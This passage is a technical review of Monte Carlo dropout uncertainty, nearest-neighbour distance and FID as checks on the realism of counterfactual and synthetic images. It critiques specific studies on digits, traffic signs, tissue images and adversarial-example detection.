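Human-drawn images again had the highest dropout mean, and Revise's had the lowest. The paper follows the usual rule that a lower spread is better, which would rank Revise first, CEM second and people third. Among the four programs, a lower spread went with a lower mean.

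Revise's mean of 0.16 is below the 0.20 that each of the five classes would get if the classifier split its probability equally. If 0.16 is the average probability of the target class, a spread of 0.03 means that the classifier gave that class a similar, usually low, probability on nearly every pass. That consistency would then be evidence that the counterfactuals had failed.

The average could also hide differences between doodles. If the target class had a probability near 1 for five of the 30 doodles and near 0 for the other 25, the average mean would be about 0.17 and the spread would still be tiny. A reader can't tell from the table whether this happened or whether all 30 doodles scored 0.16.

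The paper's appendix gives the formula for averaging p(y | x) over the passes but doesn't state which class y stands for. With five classes, the most probable one always has an average probability of at least 0.20, but CEM and Revise both scored below that. This suggests that the researchers chose the class in advance instead of using the most probable one. They most likely chose the target class, because they treat a high mean as a sign that an image represents that class well.

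Revise's failure to find counterfactuals for many of the doodles complicates this reading. Delaney and colleagues state that their chart of edit sizes includes only the successful cases, but the table of scores has no such note. Suppose Revise failed on 24 of the 30 doodles and the researchers entered zeros for those failures. If the other six had an average mean of 0.80 and an average spread of 0.15, the overall figures would be exactly 0.16 and 0.03. The low spread would then come from the missing images rather than from the classifier.

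Under either explanation, Revise's low spread isn't evidence of good images. Reporting the number of successes and scoring only those would show which explanation is correct.

### Human-made images as a standard of realism

The study provides some support for the dropout mean. People know what a 5 or a helicopter looks like, and the dropout mean ranked their edits above every program's on both data sets. It would have been hard to defend if it had ranked them below Min-Edit's barely visible changes. The result for doodles is more tentative because it comes from only five people.

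However, the task encouraged people to make images that were easy to classify. They were asked to help a program label an image, so they had reason to exaggerate the features that distinguish, say, a 5 from other digits. Min-Edit and Revise only have to change the label. People's images would therefore probably have a higher mean than the programs' images even if all of them looked equally real. The abstract of the journal version, reprinted by Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024) under the same title, proposes that differences in "explanation goals" account for the gap between people and programs.

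The comparison also lacks a program that produces images the classifier is confident about, since PIECE was not among the four. The study therefore can't show whether the dropout mean would separate a human drawing from a generated digit that looked wrong but had a mean of 0.99. It reports no softmax probabilities from a single pass without dropout. Those might have produced the same ranking, in which case the repeated passes would have added nothing to it.

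Nobody rated the finished images for realism. The paper concludes that people prefer counterfactuals closer to prototypes, but its evidence is what they drew, not which of several images they would choose. A person might immediately recognise a clumsily corrected 5 and still see that someone had altered it. People can also recognise a convincing giraffe even if they can't draw one with a computer mouse. The classifier scored averages of the participants' drawings, so even direct ratings of each drawing would not have applied to the images it scored.

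### Comparisons with people's ratings

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Keane, Kenny, Delaney and Smyth had already objected that researchers mostly rely on intuition when they claim counterfactuals are plausible. They noted that no ratings study had shown plausible counterfactuals to be closer to the original, and argued that any distance used as a proxy should be shown to relate to people's judgements.

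Delaney and colleagues describe work by Förster and colleagues, who asked people to rate counterfactuals for realism, typicality and suitability. Counterfactuals from the Förster team's own method were rated higher than those from a standard minimal-edit search. Kuhl and colleagues compared methods that account for the density of the training data with methods that do not, and found no evidence that people could tell the difference. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals to predict satisfaction from other ratings, such as feasibility and trust, and not from computed scores.

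In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) directly compared computed scores with human ratings. They used tabular data instead of images. The classifiers predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers made 85 counterfactuals with the same prototype-guided method as Proto-CF, and 167 people rated 12 each, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

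Participants answered five questions, including whether the explanation was plausible, understandable and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality score and compared it with seven computed measures, including the trust score and the average distance to the five nearest training examples.

The trust score had a correlation of 0.307 with the quality score (p = 0.004), so it accounted for only about 9% of the variation in people's ratings. The other six measures had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. On the obesity data, the trust score had moderate correlations with several ratings, while on the heart disease data, no measure was significantly related to any rating. On the mushroom data, distance to the training data was related to some ratings. Combining several measures rarely improved the predictions.

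The direction of the correlations is uncertain too. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues treat a positive correlation as agreement between a measure and people's ratings, which is correct only if they reversed the scale first. They don't report doing so. If they didn't, the correlation of 0.307 means that people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores.

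The study didn't include MC dropout, and judging whether an explanation is plausible is different from judging whether a picture looks real. Delaney's doctoral thesis, *Post-Hoc, Contrastive, Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Time Series and Image Data* (2024), concludes that the properties of good explanations do not readily carry over from tabular data to images. The weak correlations are therefore a reason to test these scores against ratings of images, but we can't use them to predict the result.

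## Dropout uncertainty in other checks on synthetic images

Many generated images go into a classifier's training set, where their usefulness for training matters more than whether they would fool a person. Some researchers have used MC dropout to choose which images to include. Others have used it to test a popular score for image generators, and a related method aims to generate images with low uncertainty.

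### Choosing traffic signs for a training set

Horn, Janssen and Houben (2021), in *Automated Selection of High-Quality Synthetic Images for Data-Driven Machine Learning*, wanted to remove the failures from a set of 215,000 generated traffic signs, 5,000 for each of 43 classes. Their program turned a photograph of a sign into a cartoon, swapped its symbol for another, and turned the cartoon back into something like a photograph. Occasionally it put the new sign at the wrong angle, added a stray symbol or gave the sign lighting that didn't match its surroundings.

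The researchers trained a classifier on real photographs only, then ran each generated image through it repeatedly with dropout on. They calculated three scores from the passes:

- PROB is the highest class probability after averaging the passes.
- STD is the standard deviation of that class's probability.
- ACC is the share of passes in which the intended class came first.

A fourth score, DISCR, came from the discriminator, the network that had learned to tell the generator's images from real ones. DISCR didn't use dropout.

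PROB and STD ignore which sign an image was meant to show. Suppose an image meant to show a speed limit of 50 came out looking like a 30, and the classifier gave "30" a probability of 0.99 on every pass. PROB would be 0.99 and STD would be 0, both excellent scores, but ACC would be 0.

Horn and colleagues removed between 5% and 95% of the images from each class, trained new classifiers on the rest and tested them on 6,315 real photographs. In separate experiments, they removed the worst-rated images, the best-rated images, or some of both. They tried removing the best-rated images because very clean images may lack the imperfections of real photographs.

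Low uncertainty was the better choice. Removing the worst-rated images by ACC significantly improved accuracy for both types of classifier, a convolutional network and a simpler support vector machine (SVM). The SVM matched its full-set accuracy with only 40% of the images, and the convolutional network with only 5%, or 10,750 images. The other three scores didn't help the SVM, but they gave the convolutional network some improvement when up to 30% of the images were removed. Removing the best-rated images, or both the best- and worst-rated, brought no significant gain.

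ACC may have done well mainly because it catches images with the wrong label. A single pass without dropout would also show whether the classifier recognises the intended sign, but Horn and colleagues didn't test this simpler check, so the benefit of repeated passes is unknown. They also didn't compare their selections with random subsets of the same size. ACC can't rate a sign that is missing from the real training data, because the classifier has no label for it.

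The researchers distinguish usefulness from realism and warn that people can misjudge which images will help a classifier. DISCR, the score that most directly measures whether an image looks real, was among those that didn't help the SVM. They point out that a discriminator focuses on the most telltale flaws of the generator it trained with.

### Tissue images and a test with pathologists

Xue, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Synthetic Augmentation with HistoGAN for Improved Histopathology Image Classification*, combined dropout with distance to choose generated images of cervical tissue. They had 2,647 real images in four classes, from normal tissue to severe precancerous changes. In their main test, they generated twice as many images as the training set contained and kept a quarter of them, in two steps:

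1. Keep the half with the lowest entropy.
2. Of those, keep the half whose latent representations are closest to the average for the intended class.

Both steps used five dropout passes. The entropy score was the average of the five passes' entropies, so it measured the uncertainty of individual passes but not the disagreement between them.

A classifier trained on real images alone was 75.4% accurate. Adding unselected generated images raised accuracy to 78.7%, and adding selected ones raised it to 82.1%. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a classifier detects, was slightly lower with selection (67.1%) than without it (69.0%), but the difference is within the variation between training runs. On images of lymph nodes, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.0% with unselected images and to 93.7% with selected ones.

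Xue and colleagues found that generated images are less informative when the model is uncertain about them, and suggest that these images are more likely to be unlike the real data. Researchers often assume the opposite about real images, that the uncertain ones near the decision boundary are the most informative.

They also asked two pathologists to compare images from before and after selection, which none of the counterfactual studies with MC dropout did. The pathologists saw ten pairs of subgroups, each pair with five images from before selection and five from after, without knowing which was which. They judged the selected images to be better in seven pairs, called two a tie and preferred the unselected images in one. If they had had no preference, they would have chosen the selected images in at least seven of the eight decided pairs about 3.5% of the time.

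This is encouraging, but the test is small and doesn't separate the effect of entropy from the effect of distance. The pathologists also found recurring faults in individual images, such as smudged chromatin (the material inside cell nuclei) and keratin with the wrong texture. Xue and colleagues don't report whether these faults were rarer after selection.

*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) describes a newer filter that keeps the synthetic images that best serve the training objective on real data. The paper reports accuracy on CIFAR-100 0.58 to 1.14 percentage points higher than with unfiltered images, depending on the generator.

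MC dropout has also been used to detect generated images. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) describes running each image 20 times through two classifiers with dropout in their final layers. The entropy of the averaged prediction was almost the same as the average entropy of the passes, so the mutual information was close to zero. The passes therefore disagreed very little, perhaps because dropout affected only the final layers.

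### The Fréchet Inception Distance

To compare whole generators, researchers usually use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They ran real and generated images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activations of a layer near the end. For each set they calculated the average of every activation and the covariances, which describe how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The score compares the two sets:

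FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr[C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½]

Here m and C are the averages and covariances for the generated images, m_w and C_w are those for the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 3 and 1.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, where a lower score is better.

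Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images to estimate the averages and covariances. They also damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and other distortions, and found that the FID rose with the amount of damage.

The FID describes a set of images as a whole, so it can't identify which of them look wrong. It also depends on Inception-v3 detecting the features that matter, which is doubtful for images unlike ImageNet photographs. For this reason, Xue and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with a classifier trained on cervical tissue when they calculated the FID of their generator.

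### Dropout inside the yardstick

Bench and Thomas (2025), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Model-Based Synthetic Image Quality Metrics*, used MC dropout to estimate when a score of this kind is trustworthy. They replaced Inception-v3 with the compressing half of an autoencoder, trained with a 10% dropout rate on 9,035 photographs of dogs, which turned each image into 256 numbers. They ran every test image through it 200 times, calculated one score for the whole set from each round, and took the standard deviation of the 200 scores. They also recorded the variance of the 256 numbers, averaged over all the images.

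If the autoencoder handles unfamiliar images poorly, both measures should be larger for them. The average score rose from 25.9 for new dog photographs to 143.9 for photographs without dogs, and its standard deviation rose from 0.019 to 0.085. Three sets of altered dog photographs fell in between, in the order the researchers expected. The variance of the 256 numbers was also higher for other subjects (0.0082) than for dogs (0.0051), but it dropped to 0.0042 when the researchers added slight noise to the dog photographs. They suggest that noise hides fine detail, leaving simpler features that depend less on any particular unit.

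Bench, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into using stochastic embedding representations*, then tested the FID itself on image sets that included medical images. They trained Inception-v3 with dropout in every convolutional layer and ran each image 20 times, the most their storage allowed. They compared each test set with a reference set made up of half of ImageNet's validation images, and measured unfamiliarity as the average distance to the five nearest reference images. Some test sets were ImageNet photographs with four small faces or mammograms (breast X-rays) pasted on top.

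| Test images | Distance to ImageNet | FID | Standard deviation of FID | Variance of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.61 | 8 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet with 1% noise | 0.63 | 16 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet with pasted faces | 0.69 | 62 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet with pasted mammograms | 0.70 | 76 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Faces | 0.75 | 321 | 0.110 | 0.005 |
| Mammograms | 0.80 | 365 | 0.350 | 0.011 |

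The standard deviation of the FID rises with distance in every row, but the variance of the activations does not. The variance is highest for ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its rank correlation with distance over the six sets is about −0.5. The researchers cite earlier work that found lower variance for unfamiliar images and attributed it to those images' smaller activations, which leave less for dropout to remove.

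Even the standard deviation of the FID stopped tracking unfamiliarity when the researchers added a lot of noise to the ImageNet photographs. It rose at first, then fell as the images lost their structure, so a low value can also come from images that are almost entirely noise.

The steady rise in standard deviation in the table is also less informative because the FID rises too. The standard deviation is about 0.11% of the FID for ImageNet and 0.10% for mammograms. In the autoencoder test, this percentage fell slightly, from 0.07% for dogs to 0.06% for other subjects. In relative terms, the scores for the least familiar images were no less stable.

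The formula explains part of this. Suppose the averages for two sets are a distance D apart, and a dropout mask moves one of them by 0.01 directly away from the other. The squared distance grows by about 0.02 × D, which is 0.06 when D is 3 and 0.36 when D is 18. The same disturbance therefore changes the score more when the sets are farther apart, even if the network handles both equally well.

Bench and colleagues added noise to the reference images and left the test images unchanged. The standard deviation of the FID rose and then levelled off, although the variability of the test images' activations stayed the same. They conclude that the standard deviation depends on the difference between the two sets of images as well as on how much the activations vary.

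In the test, the researchers compared real mammograms with ImageNet photographs. Someone evaluating a mammogram generator would instead compare its output with real mammograms, and those two sets might be close together. The standard deviation could then be small even if Inception-v3 missed the details that a radiologist looks for. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how well the FID works on each set and only assumed that it gets worse on unfamiliar images.

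The standard deviation also leaves out other errors. Bench and Thomas compared two halves of the same collection of dog photographs and got a score of 25.9, when the score should ideally be close to zero. The dropout standard deviation of 0.019 does not reflect this discrepancy.

In both studies, dropout measures confidence in the metric, not the realism of any one image. FID could be very stable for terrible images and unstable for excellent ones that were unlike the network's training data.

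### Low uncertainty as the target

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, used uncertainty to make counterfactual images rather than to score finished ones. They wanted each image to be realistic and unambiguous. In their view, low epistemic uncertainty suggests that an image resembles the training data, and low aleatoric uncertainty means that it doesn't lie between two classes.

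Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. For a new image x and a target class y,

p(x | y) is proportional to p(y | x) × p(x)

The left side is how probable the image is among examples of the target class, which they use as their definition of realism. A classifier estimates p(y | x). Estimating p(x), how probable the image is in general, would normally require a separate generative model, but they argue that low epistemic uncertainty can be used instead.

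They used predictive entropy, which is low only when both kinds of uncertainty are low. They also proved that the search doesn't need a separate entropy term. The usual classification loss, −log p(y | x), reaches its minimum of zero when the target class has a probability of 1. The entropy is also zero at that point, so minimising the loss minimises the entropy too.

The proof applies to the end of the search, not to every step. With two classes, entropy rises from 0.06 nats when the target class has a probability of 0.01 to 0.69 at 0.5, then falls back to 0.06 at 0.99. A later method, from *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lowers epistemic uncertainty from the start but lowers aleatoric uncertainty only once the target class has a probability of at least 0.5.

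For digits, Schut and colleagues used an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. At each step, the search finds the pixel that most affects the average loss and changes it by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can change each pixel up to five times, and it stops when the average probability of the target class reaches 0.99 or after 3,920 steps.

Because the search averages over an ensemble of 50 networks, a change that exploits a quirk of only one network is not enough. If one network gave the target class a probability of 0, the average could be at most 0.98. For the average to reach 0.99, every network must give the target class at least 0.5. The researchers also used adversarial training, which made the pixels the networks responded to look more like meaningful strokes.

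Schut and colleagues suggest MC dropout as a way to get the uncertainty estimates with less computation, but they didn't test it in their paper. Substituting it might weaken the method, since the thinned networks it produces tend to make the same mistakes.

They compared their method with Proto-CF and with an adversarial attack, which only tries to change the label with few alterations. On 100 MNIST digits, their images had an average IM1 score (lower is better) of 0.98, compared with 1.12 for Proto-CF and 1.11 for the attack. The total pixel change was 38.3, less than Proto-CF's 47.7 but much more than the attack's 14.4. Using more networks improved IM1 up to about ten networks, with little gain after that.

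The researchers left out IM2 because it gave similar scores to real digits of the target class and to random images from EMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters. IM1 scores differed between the two groups. But IM1 also tends to give better scores to images that go further towards the target class, so the requirement of 0.99 confidence may account for part of the method's advantage.

Despite the low uncertainty, the strokes were visibly rougher than those in real handwriting because the search changes one pixel at a time. Schut and colleagues argue that this roughness matters less for an explanation than getting the overall change right, such as adding the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9.

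### Checking an optimised score

Running the finished digits through the same 50 networks would not show whether they look realistic. The average probability would be 0.99 for every successful search, because the search doesn't stop until it reaches that value. Any mean that high keeps the standard deviation below 0.10, so nobody could use either number to tell a smooth stroke from a ragged one.

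A score is a useful check when it tends to rise and fall with quality. Optimising it can break that link, because the search keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not the image improves. Suppose a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. In an existing pool of images, those that score 2 points above average will be 1 point better in quality on average. A search that alters the pixels may instead add 2 points of error and leave the quality unchanged.

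Filtering is therefore safer than searching, but a score used to filter images cannot then be used to evaluate them. Horn and colleagues kept only the images with high ACC, so a high average ACC in the remaining set would not have been evidence of quality. They instead measured accuracy on real photographs, which had played no part in the selection.

*Few-shot Algorithm Assurance* (2024) describes a method that uses the same classifier to train an image generator and to filter its output. Training rewards the generator for images to which the classifier gives the intended label. The method then keeps only the images on which the classifier is confident, on the grounds that high confidence means an image "looks more real". But the generator was trained to get the intended label from this classifier, so the classifier's confidence is weak evidence of how the images look.

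The FID can fail in the same way. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that they could lower it substantially without improving the images, by matching how often Inception-v3 assigned each ImageNet class to the real and generated images. They also describe a generator that had an FID comparable to another's but did worse when people judged the images. That generator used a network already trained on ImageNet, which may have given it an accidental advantage on a score based on ImageNet features.

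Even choosing between saved versions of one generator by score can favour a version that scored well by chance. Xue and colleagues calculated an FID after every round of training, and it fluctuated constantly. The versions with the lowest scores, from rounds 286 and 374, produced unsatisfactory images. When the researchers smoothed the scores over neighbouring rounds, the lowest score came from round 634, which produced better images.

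For the counterfactual digits, an ensemble not used in the search would be a better check than the original 50 networks. It could still share some of their errors if it was trained on the same images. Human ratings would be more independent, but Schut and colleagues decided against them because they are hard to collect on a large scale and too slow for repeated adjustments to a method.

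## When classifier confidence and realism come apart

In Kenny and Keane's study, counterfactual digits with higher dropout means usually had smaller NN distances, with a correlation of −0.8. If both scores follow bell curves, splitting each at its median would put about 80% of images into two groups, those with a high mean and a small distance and those with a low mean and a large distance. The other 20%, where the scores disagree, show most clearly how the scores differ. But even when the scores agree, they can be misleading about realism.

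Here a mean counts as high, or a distance as small, in comparison with real held-out images of the same class.

### High mean, small distance

A generated 8 might have two clean loops and a mean probability of 0.99 for "8" across dropout passes. Its latent representation might also be 0.5 away from that of a training 8, closer than most held-out 8s are. We can then conclude that the classifier processes the picture much like the 8s in its training set.

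A copy of a training image would score at least as well. A picture that isn't a digit might too, if the classifier's inner layers discard the features that distinguish it from digits. Mukhoti and colleagues found this problem, called feature collapse, in two older network designs. They trained the networks on digits, fitted a bell curve to each class's latent representations, and used the curves to estimate how common digits were near a new image's representation. The estimates for pictures of clothing overlapped with those for digits, so the networks could map a shirt to a region where digits were common.

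An 18-layer network with limits on its weights kept the clothing apart. The limits encourage the network to satisfy

K_L × input distance ≤ latent distance ≤ K_U × input distance

for every pair of images, where K_L and K_U are fixed positive numbers. The lower limit prevents very different images from having nearly the same latent representation. If K_L is 0.1, two images that are 8 apart in pixels must be at least 0.8 apart in the latent space. A layer with fewer units than the image has pixels can't achieve this for every pair, so the limits reduce feature collapse without ruling it out.

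### Low mean, small distance

Confidence and realism also differ for the scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, if the training set contains several like it. The picture is genuine handwriting, but the classifier gives "4" a mean of 0.5. It would still be a poor counterfactual explanation for a 4, because the viewer couldn't tell which digit it was.

In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) tested which scores detect such images. They used an autoencoder to generate digits that combine features of two classes, and included some in the training set so that the networks would be familiar with ambiguous digits. They tested four network designs on new ambiguous digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. The table gives the probability that one of these images scored as more uncertain or unusual than an ordinary digit.

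| Score | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, single pass | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Highest mean probability, MC dropout | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mutual information, MC dropout | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Distance ratio (DSA) | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

DSA is the ratio of two distances between activations inside the classifier. The first is the distance from an image to the nearest training image of its predicted class. This is divided by the distance from that training image to the nearest training image of any other class. For example, suppose the classifier labels an image of a shirt as an "8". If the shirt is 12 from the nearest training 8, and that 8 is 4 from the nearest training image of another digit, the shirt's DSA is 3.

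The dropout mean detected ambiguous digits very well, while DSA did no better than chance. For clothing, DSA was almost perfect and the dropout mean was much weaker. The two kinds of score therefore detect different problems, which is a good reason to report both. However, the dropout mean was hardly better than a single pass on any of the three sets.

DSA might have done better if the training set had contained no ambiguous digits. In the layer just before the output, an image on the decision boundary can be close only to training images that the classifier is also unsure about.

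*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) compares two ways of blending handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels of a 1 and a 4 lays two faint digits on top of each other, which doesn't look like a real digit. Blending their compressed versions in an autoencoder produces a single shape that could be either digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend when the class was ambiguous. Mutual information peaked for the pixel averages but stayed roughly constant for the autoencoder's blends, so it could separate an ambiguous but plausible digit from an unnatural overlay.

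The mutual information score of 0.87 for ambiguous digits seems to contradict this. The score may be high because Weiss and colleagues compared these digits with clear ones, whose entropy is close to zero. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so it must also be close to zero for the clear digits, and even a slight disagreement between passes could rank an ambiguous digit higher.

A low mean can also result from a weakness in the classifier. Weiss and colleagues looked for ambiguous digits among the 300 MNIST test digits with the highest predictive entropy. They found only 18 candidates, few of them clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were hardly valid digits, while others were clear digits that the classifier had failed to recognise with confidence.

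### Low mean, large distance

A picture of trousers given to a digit classifier can have a mean probability of 0.4 for "7" across dropout passes and a large distance from every training digit. Both scores correctly indicate a problem, since the classifier isn't confident in the label and the training data offer little support for it.

A real digit near the decision boundary, or a minimal edit that looks unchanged to people, can get similar scores. The Revise digits that researchers described as well-formed also had a low mean. These scores are a reason to inspect an image, but they don't show that it is unrealistic.

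### High mean, large distance

Classifiers can give a very high probability to pictures that people can't recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such pictures and found some that ordinary networks classified with 99.99% confidence. In one example, a network labelled what looked like television static as a lion. These were single-pass probabilities, so they don't show whether Monte Carlo dropout would have exposed the error.

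Smith and Gal investigated this for dropout by drawing a map of possible digits. They trained a variational autoencoder to compress each digit image to two numbers, which served as its coordinates on the map. The autoencoder could also turn any other point on the map into an image. Smith and Gal decoded points across the map, ran the images through a digit classifier with dropout on, and shaded each point by the classifier's uncertainty.

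Predictive entropy was high and mutual information was low between the clusters of training digits. Images there looked like digits of uncertain class, and every dropout pass made a similarly uncertain prediction. The network was very confident in regions farther from the training data, which Smith and Gal call holes, even though the images decoded from them were essentially nonsense. It confidently labeled one of these images a "2".

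In other regions far from the data, entropy was high but mutual information was low. A small spread would be misleading there, but the low mean would still be a warning. In the holes, the mean would be high and the spread small, so neither would show that the images were far from the data.

Smith and Gal mapped mutual information, while counterfactual studies usually report the standard deviation, s. They argue that the variance can stand in for mutual information. Toure and Stephens derive a more precise approximation, which for two classes becomes

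mutual information ≈ s² / [2m(1 − m)]

where m is the mean. With a spread of 0.02, this gives 0.0008 nats at a mean of 0.50 and 0.02 nats at 0.99. The same spread therefore represents much more disagreement when the mean is high. If mutual information is close to zero, the spread must be too, so the holes would also appear on a map of the standard deviation.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method of sampling weights that comes much closer to the true posterior. Mutual information from the two methods was correlated across the map, but dropout's had holes, points where it was zero while the slower method's was clearly positive. They also generated images from a distribution they had defined, so they knew each image's probability, and the slower method's mutual information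 closely tracked it. This suggests that the holes come from dropout's crude approximation of the posterior, not from using disagreement to measure uncertainty.

Smith and Gal trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled their passes. They found that even a small ensemble filled some of the holes, but they judged this from the map and warn that an ensemble may still not match the posterior. Gal and Smith measured the benefit on photographs of cats and dogs, slightly altering some to change the label. Mutual information was higher for an altered photograph than for an unaltered one 63% of the time with one dropout network and 77% of the time with an ensemble of five.

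They also found more holes with an ensemble of ordinary networks than with one of dropout networks. In the regression test by Djupskås and colleagues, an ensemble of ordinary networks worked slightly better, so the benefit of keeping dropout on in an ensemble may depend on the task.

Nearest-neighbor distance can reveal that an image lies in a gap in the training data if the chosen representation preserves what makes the image different. But a genuine digit can also have both a high mean probability and a large distance. If none of the training 7s had a crossbar, a neatly written 7 with one could be far from all of them and still get a high probability. A large distance means that the classifier's confidence has little support from similar training examples, and someone has to look at the image to find out why.

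### Dropout uncertainty paired with density

An early attempt to combine the two kinds of evidence came from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They wanted to detect images with small changes that give a classifier the wrong label but don't mislead people. Their uncertainty score was the variance over 50 dropout passes, averaged over the classes. Their second score estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surrounded the new image in the last hidden layer:

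density(x) = sum of exp[−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²] over the training images xᵢ of that class

The width σ determines which images count as close. A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at 2σ adds only 0.02. Unlike NN distance, the density depends on many neighbours and ignores the other classes.

Feinman and colleagues expected each score to detect different images. An altered image far from its new class should have a low density even if the classifier is confident. An image close to both the new class and the decision boundary may have a normal density, but the classifier's predictions for it should vary between passes. They acknowledge that an image close to its new class but far from the boundary is hard to detect.

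Some images were altered only until the label changed, and others well past that point. The table gives the share of altered images whose scores differed from the originals' in the expected direction.

| Images | Uncertainty rose | Density fell |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, stopped when the label changed | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, continued | 60.7% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, stopped when the label changed | 83.4% | 76.4% |
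| CIFAR-10, continued | 4.0% | 98.8% |

Dropout uncertainty rose for only 4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs pushed past the boundary. Dropout alone would have made nearly all of these altered photographs look more trustworthy than the originals, but their density almost always fell. Smith and Gal found a similar problem with entropy in their test on cats and dogs. For two of their three methods of altering photographs, an altered photograph had higher predictive entropy than an ordinary or noisy one less than 8% of the time. Mutual information was higher for the altered photograph between 66% and 73% of the time.

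Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores in a simple classifier to detect altered images, which did better than either score alone. The probability that an altered image scored higher than an ordinary or noisy one was 0.926 for MNIST, 0.855 for CIFAR-10 and 0.902 for photographs of house numbers. They trained and tested the classifier on images altered by the same methods, so these figures may not apply to other kinds of alteration. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes later work that found such detectors unreliable against images optimised to pass them.

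These results support using distance alongside the dropout scores when a counterfactual search continues past the decision boundary. The search raises the dropout mean regardless, but the distance can show whether the image has also moved away from real examples. Distance is less informative for a method such as PIECE, which aims for typical activations in the layer where distance is measured.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

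An unrealistic counterfactual can still be a good explanation. If a classifier gives static a high probability of being a lion, the static accurately shows how that classifier behaves. A search restricted to realistic pictures of lions would miss this behavior.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals from faithful ones. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of images in the target class, p(x | y), and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class, p_θ(x | y), where θ denotes the classifier's weights. The two properties coincide only if the classifier has learned what real examples look like.

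They illustrate the difference with a handwritten 9 that three methods each tried to turn into a 7. One method made the smallest change it could, and its image was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The search by Schut and colleagues produced what looked like a digit with adversarial changes. Revise produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so its probabilities couldn't show which image was most realistic or most faithful.

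To estimate faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate images that represent what the classifier has learned. They start with a random image and change it in many small steps, each of which tends to raise the target class's score and adds a little noise. They repeat this to produce a set of images. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from that set, and implausibility is its average distance from real training images of the target class.

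The paper's own method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual with a high target probability, a high score before the softmax and low uncertainty, while limiting the distance from the original. On MNIST, with a simple network, its counterfactuals were slightly more faithful than those from the minimal search and Revise, but clearly less plausible. Its unfaithfulness was 0.243, compared with 0.247 for the minimal search and 0.248 for Revise, and its implausibility was 0.420, compared with 0.344 and 0.301. The unfaithfulness measure also favours ECCCo, because the comparison images come from a process that raises the same pre-softmax score.

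The plausibility scores, which are based on distance, also didn't always match the researchers' judgement. A version of ECCCo that searches a simplified image space scored slightly worse on implausibility than Revise on both networks (0.306 and 0.310, compared with 0.301 each time), but the researchers thought its images looked much better. This was their own impression, not the result of a rating study.

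How to treat a counterfactual with a high mean and a large distance therefore depends on its purpose. The static labelled "lion" is useful to someone checking a classifier for faults. Someone who wants to know how a real 9 would have to differ to become a 7 needs a realistic image, and needs to know how much of its realism came from a generator.

### Controls for the paired check

The same classifier, with the same settings, should first score real held-out images of the target class, including awkward handwriting and digits it misclassifies as well as neat ones. If a generated 8 has a higher mean confidence than 95% of real 8s, it is unusually easy to classify, but not necessarily more realistic.

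The check also needs images that it ought to flag, because dropout uncertainty isn't always higher for unfamiliar images. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained simple networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with a dropout rate of 0.5 and varying numbers of training images, and ran each test image 30 times. For large networks with few training images, and for small networks with many, average mutual information was lower for house numbers than for ordinary test photographs, and it was worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. With digits and clothing, dropout gave higher uncertainty to the clothing at every size they tried.

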